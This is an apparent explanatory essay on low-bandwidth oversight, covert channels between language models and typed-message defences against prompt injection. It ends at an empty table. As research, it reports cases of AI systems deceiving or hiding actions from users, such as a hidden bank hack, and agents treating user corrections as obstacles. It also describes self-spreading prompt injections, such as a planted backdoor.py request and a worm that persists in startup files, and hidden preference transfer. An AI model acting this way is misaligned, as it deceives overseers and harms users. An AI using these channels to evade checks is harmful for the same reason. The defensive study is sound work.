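Interpreting real sentences takes far more work. In the discussion under his post *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai, a long-standing critic of the scheme, asked how the group would find the meaning of a subtly ambiguous twenty-word sentence. In Christiano's sketch, the group tries every place to cut the sentence in two, asks for the likely meanings of each half, and then asks which combinations are plausible. It finds the meanings of each half by cutting that half up in the same way. There are about 1.8 billion ways to divide twenty words down to single words, and Christiano acknowledged that working through the whole tree would be exponentially slow. He also thought the group would probably miss the less obvious meaning unless it searched a very large database or deliberately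 looked for nearby readings. The group could avoid most of the work by storing the meaning of each phrase the first time a member works it out, but its members would then have shared state.

### Why small pieces might be safe

Christiano called a member corrigible if it cooperates with whoever it is talking to, which includes being honest, volunteering useful information and following instructions. An attack is a sequence of messages that makes a member stop cooperating. Members can also go wrong by chance, but a large group can usually tolerate that because two members rarely go wrong at once. An attack, however, works on every copy, so a clever argument that turns one copy into a saboteur does the same to any other copy that reads it. Agents that all run on the same language model have the same problem.

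Christiano's solution, "security amplification", starts from the hope that any attack on one member must have some minimum complexity. If the group can keep breaking questions into simpler ones until every piece is below that minimum, no member ever receives an attack. The simplest attack on the group must then be more complex than the simplest attack on a member. Building a group whose members are themselves groups should raise the minimum again, and repeating this should eventually raise it beyond what any attacker could produce.

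This needs a measure of complexity. Christiano imagined picking questions at random by a mixture of harmless methods, and defined the complexity of a question *Q* as

*k*(*Q*) = −log μ(*Q*),

where μ(*Q*) is the probability of picking *Q*. Half the time, the method is to generate some other question and then pick one of the sub-questions that come up in answering it. "When did this event happen?" might come up when someone asks whether the event helped cause the Great Depression, or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu.

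If each question has 16 sub-questions, the process goes from a given question to a given sub-question with probability 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32. A sub-question that could have come from more than 32 equally likely questions is therefore more probable than any one of them, and so simpler. For a sub-question to be simpler in this sense, the split must discard about 5 bits of information about the original question. Christiano was certain that this was not the right definition of simplicity, but expected that someone would find a better one. Without a better definition, the claim that every complex question breaks into simpler ones remains unproven.

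### Checking every possible input

Another advantage of a member with a finite set of inputs is that its operators can try all of them in advance. Saunders pointed out that they could then record the response to each input and replace the member with the resulting lookup table. Anyone who doubts that a very large number of lookup tables could do a task should therefore doubt that low-bandwidth oversight could.

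Christiano's test relied on sampling questions for a careful human member, such as an AI researcher briefed on every known danger. A person writing one question every 30 seconds for a working year produces about 200,000, so ten people produce 2 million. He guessed that people looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, so he thought it would be easy to find out whether 100 million random questions included an attack. He felt "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ questions (about 27 bits) and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰ (about 100 bits), but did not know where between them attacks would begin. Both figures are intuitions about people, so they are weak evidence about language models.

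Saunders converted the range into text. The lower end, 10⁸ inputs, is roughly ten words of typical English, or any two words from a vocabulary of 10,000. The upper end is roughly 38 words of typical English, or any seven words from that vocabulary. The counts of arbitrary words matter more for security, because an attacker doesn't have to write typical, predictable English. By that count, a four-word fragment such as "the cast rescues it" is one of 10¹⁶ possibilities, or about 53 bits, so the film-review group is well past the level Christiano felt safe with.

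People can exhaustively check fewer inputs than models can. The table uses Christiano's rate for ten people and, for illustration, an assumed rate of 1,000 inputs per second for a model.

| Bits the member can see | Possible inputs | Ten people | One model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | under an hour | 1 second |
| 20 | about 1 million | 6 months | 17 minutes |
| 27 | about 134 million | 67 years | 37 hours |
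| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 550,000 years | 35 years |
| 50 | about 1.1 quadrillion | 560 million years | 36,000 years |

A thousand times as much computing power lets the operators check only ten more bits. With a thousand such models, they could check 40 bits in under two weeks, but 50 bits would take 36 years. A person or another program also has to judge whether each response is acceptable.

The first column includes everything the member can see when it responds. If it receives a 10-bit question and then three 10-bit answers to its own sub-questions, it sees 40 bits, even though no message was longer than 10 bits. Christiano's design limits this total by sending new questions to fresh copies.

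Most agents in use also read instructions, files and the output of their tools. Even if an agent receives only 10-bit messages from other agents, nobody can check its response to every short text file it might open. To check its response to every possible input, the operators would have to limit everything it reads, not just messages from other agents.

Language models complicate checking because they often choose their words partly at random and may respond differently to the same input. Operators could run each input many times, or they could approve one response to each input and use the stored table in place of the model. The table is safer because its responses are fixed, while a model that recognises a test might behave well during the check and badly afterwards. But the table only works for the few bits that the operators have managed to check.

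### Harmless steps that add up

Someone could check every member of a group perfectly and still know little about the group. A NAND gate, a basic component of computers, takes two bits and outputs one. It has four possible inputs, so anyone can check them all in a minute. But engineers can build any digital circuit out of NAND gates, including one that runs a virus, and every gate in it will work correctly.

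Christiano gave an example in which a group goes wrong even though each step is a sensible question and no member has been attacked or means any harm. One member asks "What does the user want?" and receives a description of the user's values. It then asks "What behavior is best according to those values?" The description is bound to be wrong somewhere, but the member asks the second question as if it were complete. A group that acts on the answer pursues the mistaken description and treats any correction from the user as an obstacle to its plan.

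When readers pressed him on this, Christiano suggested a different second question: given that this is my best guess about the user's values, what should I do? That wording leaves room to check the guess with the user. He also advised against asking for the fastest way to make someone toast without asking about the drawbacks of each method. So the person who designs the questions has to know which ones are dangerous, and Christiano accepted that being sensible would not be enough. He expected progress in the theory of what makes a group incorrigible to make the problem manageable.

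He was less clear about a second danger. Members repeat and build on some ideas they receive and drop others, so a pattern that is likely to be repeated can spread through the group and may come to act like an agent with its own goals. He thought that applying security amplification to whole groups would probably deal with this, but he found the question confusing and said that the tools to analyse it were missing. Limiting each member's input does not obviously help, because the pattern could be spread over so many members that none of them sees enough of it to object.

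### What the members can no longer see

Other objections concern the members. Someone who speaks French and English well can translate a sentence without being able to explain how. If no member may see the whole sentence, the group can't use that skill, and Christiano accepted that the translation would get worse. He called the result an "impoverished overseer", a member who can answer only the billion most common questions.

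Wei Dai argued that helpfulness is like translation. To help someone properly, a person uses their sense of what that someone is like to work out what they meant, and weighs the request against their other interests. People can do this when they see a request in context, but mostly can't write down how. Dai expected that a member that sees only fragments would lose this ability, become too literal and misread requests without noticing. Restricting what members see would then remove the judgement that made them trustworthy.

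Christiano replied that the group could learn what it lacked from outside sources, such as dictionaries or human experts. Dai answered that the same problem would arise with the expert. If the group sends the expert large chunks, something in them might corrupt the expert, and if it sends small chunks, the expert can't apply the whole skill either.

Dai imagined an AI that is asked to make some money and secretly hacks into the user's bank because it doesn't know the user would object. Christiano considered this a failure of competence, which a reasonably able system could probably avoid. He would consider the AI incorrigible if it hid the hack because it knew the user would otherwise stop it. He agreed that a small set of simple responses couldn't reliably spot ambiguities, but hoped the ability would develop as the group grew.

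This answer is fair if the aim is to prevent plots, but it is less reassuring for operators who want to prevent harm of any kind. A language model trained to refuse dangerous requests can refuse only those it recognises, and a member asked which of two numbers is larger cannot tell whether they relate to a recipe or the production of a nerve agent.

Dai still asked why anyone would use people, or models trained on people, as "human transistors". If each member follows explicit rules on tiny inputs, he argued, the designers might as well write a program. Christiano replied that amplification could turn a correct but hopelessly slow method into a fast one, and that even a person restricted to small inputs can express much more than hand-written code. The first reason seemed more important to him. After going through the low-bandwidth version in detail, Saunders was more nervous about whether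 the approach would work.

### Ought's film reviews

Saunders noted that if high-bandwidth oversight fails, low-bandwidth oversight will fail too, so it makes sense to test the easier version first. Ought (2020), a research group where Saunders worked, tested one part of it, namely whether people can judge an argument correctly when each of them sees only one step. This was an experiment in "factored cognition", which divides thinking into small tasks that people can do without knowing the context.

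An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false. Either way, the expert then built the best argument for the claim, using quotes from the review and, in the larger arguments, intermediate claims. A second expert added quotes meant to undermine each step. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to be valid, and at least four judges rated each step. The group accepted a claim only if every step passed. Ought analysed 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false, and collected 2,722 judgements.

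Judges who saw a claim with no argument did no better than chance. With two levels of argument and the most favourable scoring rule, the group accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. It was right 69% of the time, while rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time. But Ought chose that rule after seeing the results, and the rule almost gave the most sceptical judge a veto over a step. Under another rule, which used the median judge and a higher threshold, accuracy fell to 55%, and four in ten accepted claims were false. Two levels of argument were not clearly better than one.

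Many of the errors came from missing context. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The critic called them "kids" and "brats", which sounds like teenagers, but meant immature adults and mentioned elsewhere that one was a college graduate. The evidence against the claim was spread over the review, so the second expert could not fit it into a short quote. Judges also tended not to notice when an argument left out something it needed. The group also rejected some true claims, such as that a film was good, when the evidence was a whole paragraph rather than any one sentence.

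These judges saw much more text than a low-bandwidth member would. A 200-character quote is about 35 words, near the top of Saunders's range, and a judge usually saw several. The judges were also people, and language models might do better or worse. Still, although the experts arguing for false claims had to use real quotes from the review, judges who each saw one step often accepted their arguments.

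## Is a language model easier or harder to manipulate with a short message than a person?

The argument for short answers assumes that a few bits cannot manipulate the reader. For human readers, the best-known evidence comes from two role-plays in 2002. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played an AI locked in a box, and another person played its gatekeeper. They talked in a private text chat for at least two hours. Both gatekeepers let the AI out, even though Yudkowsky had promised to pay them $10 in the first game and $20 in the second if it was still in the box at the end.

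Outsiders don't know how Yudkowsky did it, because the players agreed to reveal only the result. He calls the games "strictly anecdotal evidence". He later played three more for higher stakes, won one and stopped. Other people have kept playing. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes one of their games, and one person who regularly played the AI had three wins and three losses by the end of 2013.

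The rules that Yudkowsky wrote after the second game forbid the gatekeeper to stop talking, walk away or arrange for the AI's destruction before time is up. People who have won as the AI advise studying the gatekeeper, fitting the arguments to that person's weaknesses and controlling the pace. An oracle that can only answer "yes" or "no" can do none of this. Yudkowsky once described a harder game in which the gatekeeper can end play at any moment and has promised to do so at once, which leaves the AI a single sentence. He thought he would have a decent chance of winning as the AI if the stakes were huge, but he never played it. Even one sentence contains hundreds of bits, and it is hard to imagine a single character changing anyone's mind.

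The rules of the role-plays also say that tricking the gatekeeper doesn't count. If the gatekeeper accepts a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape, the AI still hasn't won. But a short answer is most likely to do harm through this kind of trick, when the reader acts on it because it looks like good advice. Limiting the oracle to a few bits prevents the persuasion that worked in the role-plays, but a person who asks which of two software libraries to install can still be told to install the bad one.

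In their 2012 paper on oracles, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom remarked that putting an interpreter AI between the oracle and the human doesn't improve security. The operators would have the same doubts about an interpreter clever enough to understand everything the oracle might be doing, and the oracle may be able to manipulate a less clever one. The same problem applies to nearly every agent that receives messages in a group of agents.

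### When sender and receiver know the same things

In April 1775, Paul Revere arranged for one lantern to be shown from a church steeple in Boston if the British troops were leaving by land, and two if by sea. The signal carried a single bit. The people watching from across the river already knew what the troops were after and whom to warn, so they needed only that bit to know which plan to follow.

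Information theory can measure how much a receiver's existing knowledge shortens the message it needs. Let *X* be the plan the sender wants the receiver to carry out, and *Y* everything the receiver already knows. Explaining the plan to someone without that knowledge takes about *H*(*X*) bits on average, where *H* is the entropy, the average uncertainty about which plan it is. Explaining it to this receiver takes only about *H*(*X* | *Y*) bits, the average uncertainty left once *Y* is known. For example, a plan of 1,000 English words takes up roughly 48,000 bits as stored text, but if both sides hold the same numbered list of 1,000 such plans, the sender can pick one with ten bits.

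Revere had to arrange the code beforehand. Two copies of a language model haven't arranged one, but they start with the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds. They therefore share the same knowledge, habits and associations, and each can guess what the other would mean by a given signal. Guessing is easy if the signal has an obvious meaning and much harder if it is, say, a 3 in a bug report's severity field.

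The bound of 2ᵇ × *q* still holds here, but shared knowledge can raise *q*, the chance that a random message leads to disaster. A stranger who receives a random 5-bit code will probably ignore it, but a receiver that starts one of its 32 plans in response to each code will always act. Operators who estimate *q* by imagining how a person would react to each message could therefore greatly underestimate it.

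### Number lists that pass on a preference

The clearest evidence that models pick up things from each other that people can't see is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A model called the teacher receives instructions to love cats and think about them all the time.
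2. The teacher continues lists of random-looking numbers. Given 378, 232, 489 and 550, for example, it adds more three-digit numbers.
3. The experimenters throw away every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. They fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, which means training an existing model further. The student starts as the same model as the teacher but never sees the instructions about cats.
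5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names cats, although no list mentioned an animal. The rate depends heavily on the training method. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) used 25,800 lists in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. A student whose weights could all change named cats 3% of the time. Another student, which kept its original weights and learned only a very small add-on (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA), named cats 87% of the time.

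Nief and colleagues concluded that the whole effect is a by-product of LoRA. Feng and colleagues disagree, because full fine-tuning also passed on the preference when they used far more lists. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect is fragile. A student that had learned a preference for wolves mentioned them in 50% of its answers when it had the same standing instructions as in training, which identified it as Qwen. Without those instructions, it mentioned them in 13%, not far above the original model's 9%.

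The lists can transmit more than a preference for an animal. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), Morgulis and Hewitt biased the teacher model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity instead of giving it written instructions. The student models became more likely to produce whole phrases such as "AI is superior to humans", though these remained improbable. The effect appeared in all four models they tested.

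These channels are not narrow. Ten numbers of up to three digits can carry about 100 bits, so 25,800 lists can carry about 2.6 million, while naming one animal out of a thousand takes only about ten bits. So the experiments don't show that a tight message limit would fail, but they do show that a schema doesn't determine everything a message conveys. Every list passed a strict check that it contained only numbers, and the choice of numbers still depended on the cats.

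### One choice at a time

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested a much narrower channel, a verdict on which of two answers is better. An unbiased student model wrote five number lists for each prompt. The judge was another copy of the same model, instructed to love a particular animal. For each list, the experimenters calculated how much more likely the judge was to write it with those instructions than with neutral ones. They labelled the list with the highest score "preferred" and the list with the lowest "rejected".

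They then trained the student on up to 30,000 of these pairs using direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. They trained a second student on the same pairs with the labels reversed. Both students answered multiple-choice questions about their favourite animal, and the experimenters compared each with a control student whose judge had no bias. The table shows how often the trained student gave the judge's favourite animal a higher probability than the control did.

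| Judge's favourite | Normal labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 80% | 2% |
| Lion | 96% | 4% |
| Panda | 44% | 28% |

For cats and lions, the direction of the labels was enough to push the student's preference up or down. Magistrali and colleagues describe the channel as one bit per pair. This is an undercount, because the judge's scores also determined which two of the five lists formed the pair. There are 20 ways to pick a best and a worst list from five, so each pair could carry up to about 4.3 bits, and the whole training set up to 130,000 bits.

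A bigger reservation is that the experimenters read the judge's scores from its internal probabilities, which agents exchanging messages would not normally see. Magistrali and colleagues also tried a judge that simply named one of two lists. If its labels had carried the bias, the student trained on the normal labels should have beaten the one trained on reversed labels on well over half the questions. It won on none for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. A judge that had acquired the bias through training did better for lions (84%) and pandas (62%) but still failed for cats (2%). The evidence is therefore good that choices between two options can carry a hidden preference, but much weaker that a model passes one on when it only states its choice.

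### Banning the symbols that carry a trait

One obvious defence is to find the symbols that carry the trait and forbid them. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, tested this on two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, across 192 combinations of model, trait and format. Eight of the 16 traits were a love of some rare animal, and the other eight were emotions. The teachers wrote in six formats that contain no words: three-digit numbers, clusters of punctuation, clusters of mathematical operators, hexadecimal codes, DNA-like strings and single lines of code.

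For each combination, Kim and Choi compared a teacher that had the trait with a neutral one and looked for the character that the trait teacher overused most at a given position. They banned that character at that position, had both teachers write again, and repeated this until they could not distinguish any remaining overuse from noise. For example, the teacher that loved slugs wrote 8 as the second digit slightly too often. After they banned that, it overused 3 as the third digit, and after they banned that too, it overused 8 as the third digit. They found no further overuse after the third ban.

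Of the 192 cases, 131 had an overused character to ban, and in 102 of those a new overused character appeared after the first ban. Kim and Choi compare this to squeezing a balloon, which bulges somewhere else. No new overused character appeared in 24 runs that compared neutral teachers with each other.

The researchers also tried banning every digit. The snail teacher, which still had instructions to write numbers, began to write "Snail", which made up 1.9% of the items in its lists. When they banned the name too, fragments such as "sna" made up 2.6%. When they also banned its first three letters, two-letter fragments made up 2.4%.

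The teachers described so far had their trait in their instructions. Teachers that had instead learned it through fine-tuning showed no overused characters in any of 144 cases. Their traits did appear as animal names when Kim and Choi banned a format's whole vocabulary. But fine-tuning had mainly made the first fragment of the animal's name more likely, and banning that fragment left no further trace of the trait.

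The important measure for a receiver is how much of the trait a student learns. Kim and Choi measured this for one pair of traits, ravens and snails, in number lists from Qwen3-4B. Banning four features (a feature is one character at one position) left 64% of the transfer. The widest ban they tested on students covered fourteen features and left 26%. Under that ban, the two teachers' character frequencies still differed by 81% of the original amount, so this difference was a poor guide to how much the student learned. In another test, Kim and Choi replaced every number after the first three with a fixed value, which left the teachers free to choose only the commas, the spacing and when to stop. The students still differed depending on their teacher, but the effect was in the opposite direction.

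The transfer that the bans were meant to reduce was small to begin with. In the baseline runs, training on the raven teacher's lists instead of the snail teacher's raised the odds of "raven" over "snail" by about 2 to 4%. The experiment covered only two bans and one pair of traits, so it doesn't show what a wider ban would have done.

The balloon effect is a good argument against filters that remove suspicious symbols one at a time, but a weaker one against a message limit, because the early bans removed hardly any capacity. Banning 8 as the second digit, for example, leaves 900 of the 1,000 three-digit combinations and lowers the maximum from 9.97 bits to 9.81. A sender with only two allowed answers has far fewer other ways to transmit a trait. The test with fixed numbers also suggests that an ordinary program should write the commas and spaces, so that the agent supplies only the values.

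As an alternative to banning symbols, Kim and Choi also replaced the activity of a small group of the teacher's components with activity from a neutral teacher while the original teacher wrote. This roughly halved the transfer, while doing the same to a random group of components had no detectable effect. Unlike a message limit, this method requires access to the sender's internals.

All these results come from training a model on another model's outputs. The students changed because training adjusted their weights to imitate thousands of lists or follow thousands of verdicts, whereas reading a message leaves an agent's weights unchanged. Subliminal learning becomes a danger for a group of agents if their developers later train a model on the transcripts. Limiting the size of each message would then do little, because the student learns from all the messages together.

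### Messages that a model only reads

Other experiments don't change the model's weights. *Model Hypnosis* (Boix-Adsera and Tessler, 2026) found that irrelevant details in a model's input, each with a weak effect, can have a strong effect together if they all push the model's answer the same way. In one experiment, twelve metadata fields, such as a region and a retry count, came before a question about whether the model preferred 5 or 7. Each field had six possible values, so together they carried at most about 31 bits. Qwen3-14B almost never chose 5 with one set of values and almost always chose it with another.

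Irrelevant text also changed the answers of models that reason before answering. Claude Sonnet 5 answered that it was conscious in either none or all of the test runs, depending on which animals appeared in an irrelevant list. Typing errors in an unrelated story raised GPT-5.6-terra's share of "yes" answers to a moral question from 31% to 87%.

These questions had no clear right answer, so the results are little evidence of whether irrelevant details could make a model run a program it had good reason to refuse. But agents often face such choices. An agent choosing between two libraries that both appear to work has no strong reason to prefer either, so a weak influence might be enough to decide its choice.

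Boix-Adsera and Tessler suggest that if nobody can detect or remove such cues in ordinary language, agents may have to communicate in a formal or semi-formal language that doesn't allow them. Their own metadata result shows that a fixed format is not enough, because twelve fields with six options each would be a valid typed message. A tight limit should help more, because a 5-bit message has room for only one such field, and the strong effects mostly came from combining several. But if the receiver can still see earlier messages, it may collect all twelve fields over time.

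*Mind Viruses* (2026) describes an earlier study, *Thought Virus*, in which one agent could shift the dispositions of the agents it talked to without either side noticing. *Mind Viruses* itself is about open persuasion, in which an agent spreads a goal by arguing for it in ordinary messages. Restricting agents to a fixed list of answers would block the arguments, but not necessarily hidden influence that doesn't depend on what the words mean.

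*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that models used to check answers to reasoning problems often approved inputs with almost no content, in the worst cases up to 80% of the time. A human marker would hardly ever do that. In this respect a model is easier to manipulate than a person, because a very short input can change its output by means other than persuasion. Restricting messages to a fixed list of answers would exclude these particular inputs, but the operators would still need to know how the receiver reacts to each answer on the list.

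Irrelevant details also influence people. Psychologists have found that an arbitrary number can shift a person's later estimate towards it, an effect called anchoring. Nobody knows how far a skilled sender could push a person by combining many such effects, because nobody can ask the same person the same question thousands of times without them remembering.

### What operators can do with a model

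Researchers can test a model repeatedly from the same starting point, which they can't do with a person. Boix-Adsera and Tessler measured each non-reasoning model's answers to 12,000 versions of the prompt for every combination of cue and question. Operators can study a receiving agent in a similar way. They can save everything the agent had in front of it when it read a message, then run it again from that point without the message or with a different one. If the agent deletes a folder after "yes" and leaves it alone after "no", they know the message changed what it did. Nobody could rerun the role-plays this way to find out which of Yudkowsky's sentences had changed the gatekeeper's mind.

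For a short list, operators can try every message in advance, as in low-bandwidth oversight, but only in the situations they think of.

Operators can also give a receiving model no memory of earlier messages, so that it reads each one as if it were the first and no sender can wear it down. A person who has been talking for two hours may be tired, curious or fond of the other player, and can't choose to forget the conversation. Removing the model's memory only works if it has no other access to what was said earlier. In *Mind Viruses*, agents that had adopted an idea wrote it into files, and the idea survived resets because later agents read those files.

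An AI sending a message to another AI may be able to run a copy of the receiver, test thousands of messages on it, and send the one that works best. A sender that is itself a copy of the receiver has some idea of how the receiver will react even without testing. An AI trying to manipulate a human gatekeeper can't rehearse this way, because it can't copy the person.

Taking a vote among ten copies of the receiver would add little protection, because the copies share the same weaknesses, as Christiano's group members do, while ten people would have different ones.

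### Does it help to use different models?

If copies are vulnerable because they share so much, operators could use one model as the sender and another as the receiver. This appears to help a good deal with number lists. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports tests of whether preferences for cats, dogs and tigers passed between an OLMo model and a Qwen model, in both directions. In four of the six tests, the receiver named the animal less often after training than before. The largest rise was from 11.9% to 13.2%, for dogs.

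Skills transfer in a similar way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained student models on a teacher's answers to ordinary instructions. The teacher was a version of Qwen3.6 that counted letters with 97.6% accuracy. A student that began as the same model got better at counting letters, though it remained far worse than the teacher. A student from a different family, Nemotron, did not improve, scoring 9.8% before training and 9.5% after.

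Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, looked at which shared features matter. They used small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, and trained students under many different settings. They counted how often a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any of the control students did. Results for four kinds of pair, with the typical size of the effect in the students that passed this test, were:

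| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models was usually weak, but Tang and colleagues found some in every kind of pair they tested. It was occasionally strong, and the largest rise between Pythia models with different starting weights and data order was 61 points. In Pythia, the strongest cases often came after long training that also made the student worse at language. An operator who pairs different models can expect less transfer on average, but can't rule out strong transfer in a particular pair without testing it.

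The advantage also depends on what the student learns from. In other experiments by Tang and colleagues, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, which contain far more information than the teacher's chosen word alone. Using the same model for both teacher and student gave no consistent advantage. In 13 of 30 pairings, a teacher built from a different model passed on more of the preference than one built from the student's own model.

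Hidden preferences pass between different models more easily through ordinary language than through numbers. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which teacher models with a hidden preference answered everyday questions, and filters removed every answer that seemed to reveal it. The preference still reached student models built on other models. Later work found faint traces of meaning in the answers, which people and models could often detect by reading them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that effects hidden in a selection of preference pairs also carry over to different student models. The selection can be much smaller than the full dataset, for instance 25,000 pairs out of 740,000.

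Using different models and restricting messages to typed values work better together than separately. A list of numbers from one model seems to affect another copy of that model mainly through associations that a different model is less likely to share. Prose also carries meaning that any model that knows the language can understand, so using a different model helps less when messages are in prose.

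Using a different model as the receiver gives only partial protection against messages that influence a model as it reads them. Boix-Adsera and Tessler tested prompts designed for one model on 15 others. In most pairs, the second model moved in the same direction as the first, especially when both belonged to the same family. Lists of animals carried over more reliably than typing errors. Different models also learn from much of the same public text, so a sender and receiver from rival companies would both know that two lanterns in a church steeple meant the British were coming by sea.

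## Do typed messages stop harmful instructions from passing between agents?

Most attacks on agents are much cruder than a preference hidden in a list of numbers. Someone writes an instruction in plain English, puts it where an agent will read it, and the agent obeys. Suppose one agent reads bug reports from strangers and sends a summary to a second agent, which can edit the software's code. One stranger describes a real fault in how the program stores passwords, then asks the reader to add a file called backdoor.py. If the first agent copies that request into its summary, the second may carry it out, because it can't reliably tell a stranger's words from its operators' instructions.

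Harmful instructions can pass between agents as prompt injections, and the injected text can include instructions to copy it to other agents. *Prompt Infection* (2024) describes an attack in which the first agent to open a contaminated document repeats the malicious prompt to the next agent, which does the same. The agents add private data to a note passed along with the prompt, until it reaches an agent that can send the data out. The attack in *AgentWorm* (2026) also survives restarts, because the infected agent writes the instructions into a file that its software loads at the start of every session. One of these instructions is to attach the full text of the attack to the agent's messages in shared channels.

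These attacks work only if messages can contain sentences. Engineers have built several systems that block such messages, and the systems differ mainly in how much information they let through.

### Variables that the acting model can't read

The programmer Simon Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes things between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the steps are:

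1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it, stores it as $VAR1 and tells the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to show $VAR2 to the user.

The privileged model, which has the tools, never receives the text of the email, so an instruction in the email can't reach it. The quarantined model may still follow the instruction and write a false summary, which the user will then read. Willison called the solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and a single mistake that lets untrusted text through would undo the protection. CaMeL, a later system from Google DeepMind, also checks where the data in each variable may go. Willison welcomed this as a fix for a flaw in the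 original pattern.

The pattern is no use when the privileged model has to base a decision on the untrusted text. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested a strict split on 232 software bugs. The model that read the bug reports sent nothing back to the other model, which fixed none of the bugs.

Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model only has to sort text into a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it on to another model. The quarantined model is then a low-bandwidth oracle that answers a model instead of a person. Most of the later systems extend this design.

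### A single true or false

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025), as summarised by Willison, describes a map-reduce pattern. For example, an agent has to find this month's invoices and send them to the accounts department. A separate sub-agent reads each file and returns true if it is relevant and false if it isn't. Malicious text in a file can affect whether that file is sent, but not what happens to any other file. If the file is sent, its whole text goes to the accounts department, where another agent may read it.

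*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a general system from Microsoft that includes this kind of exception. Every piece of data has a label that records whether it came from a trusted source and who may read it, and anything derived from several pieces takes the most restrictive of their labels. Before the agent does anything consequential, an ordinary program checks the labels against a policy. The labels can also record the data's type, ranked by how much information it can carry, from true/false values to choices from a list to free text. A policy can therefore let an agent act on an untrusted true/false value but block untrusted text, on the grounds that a true/false value gives the untrusted source only one bit of influence.

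In one FIDES example, a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting it finds to the calendar. The quarantined model answers "true". The agent then creates an event using details taken directly from the email, which are stored in a variable the agent can't read. The one-bit answer determines whether the agent creates an event but doesn't restrict what the event contains. That is fine for a meeting, but if the task were to pay an invoice, a stranger could supply the account number. FIDES can prevent this with a stricter policy that requires the details to be trusted too.

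Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, travel, banking and chat tasks and 36 goals for an attacker. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES. Without attacks, FIDES lowered the share of tasks completed from 75% to 59% for office work, from 70% to 41% for travel, from 99% to 53% for banking and from 93% to 48% for chat. They left typed outputs out of the version they tested because most of the tasks didn't need them, so the results are good evidence for the labels but no evidence for typed messages.

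### A bug report in 179 bits

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) tests this more directly. Its quarantined agent may send whole numbers, decimals, true/false values and choices from a list that the designer has vetted. It can combine several of these in one message, including in short arrays, but can't send free text.

Their most demanding case was fixing bugs. The quarantined agent reads the bug report, explores a copy of the code and fills in a form with the type of bug and the relevant parts of the code. A planner that has seen only the form and a clean copy of the code then writes three plans in plain English. A judge that has read the bug report compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one. The privileged agent receives the form and the chosen plan and fixes the bug.

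The table shows how many bits pass from the bug report to the privileged agent, assuming 4,096 files of 1,024 lines each and a form that lists five regions of code.

| Field | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Category of bug | 52 | 5.7 |
| Scope of the fix | 3 | 1.6 |
| File, for each region | 4,096 | 12 |
| Role of the region, such as "suspected source" | 8 | 3 |
| First and last line of the region | 524,800 pairs | 19 |
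| Five regions together | | 170 |
| Number of the best plan | 3 | 1.6 |
| **Total** | | **179** |

This message is typed, but at 179 bits it is hardly low-bandwidth. The 2ᵇ × *q* bound is too loose to be useful at that size, and nobody could try every possible form in advance. Stored as text, 179 bits is 22 characters, enough for "delete all the tests". The privileged agent is protected because it reads the bits as line numbers and categories. The bits would become an instruction only if the agent decoded them into letters, and Jacob and colleagues keep arrays short to prevent that.

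The plan can be in plain English because the planner never saw the bug report. The rule restricts text by its source, so text from a clean source can be any length.

In the online shopping case, product reviews may contain harmful instructions. The quarantined agent reads each review and gives it two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. That makes 121 possible pairs, or 6.9 bits per review. The privileged agent bases its decision on the median of each score and the number of reviews. The scores for 100 reviews can carry 692 bits, but the two medians carry at most about 9. Taking the median also limits the influence of any single review. If 99 reviews get a score of 8 and the last contains an instruction that makes the quarantined agent score it 0, the median is still 8.

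The third case was a calendar assistant that negotiates a meeting time by email. The quarantined agent turns the other person's emails into a list of time slots, and a description of the meeting is passed in a variable that the privileged agent can't read.

Jacob and colleagues compared each system with an undefended version. The shopping tests used 500 requests, the calendar tests used 100 pairs of people, and the bug tests used 180 real bugs. The attacks were a review claiming that the product was a banned substance, an email asking for the user's whole calendar, and a bug report asking for an extra file.

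| Case | Tasks done, undefended | Tasks done, typed | Attacks succeeded, undefended | Attacks succeeded, typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
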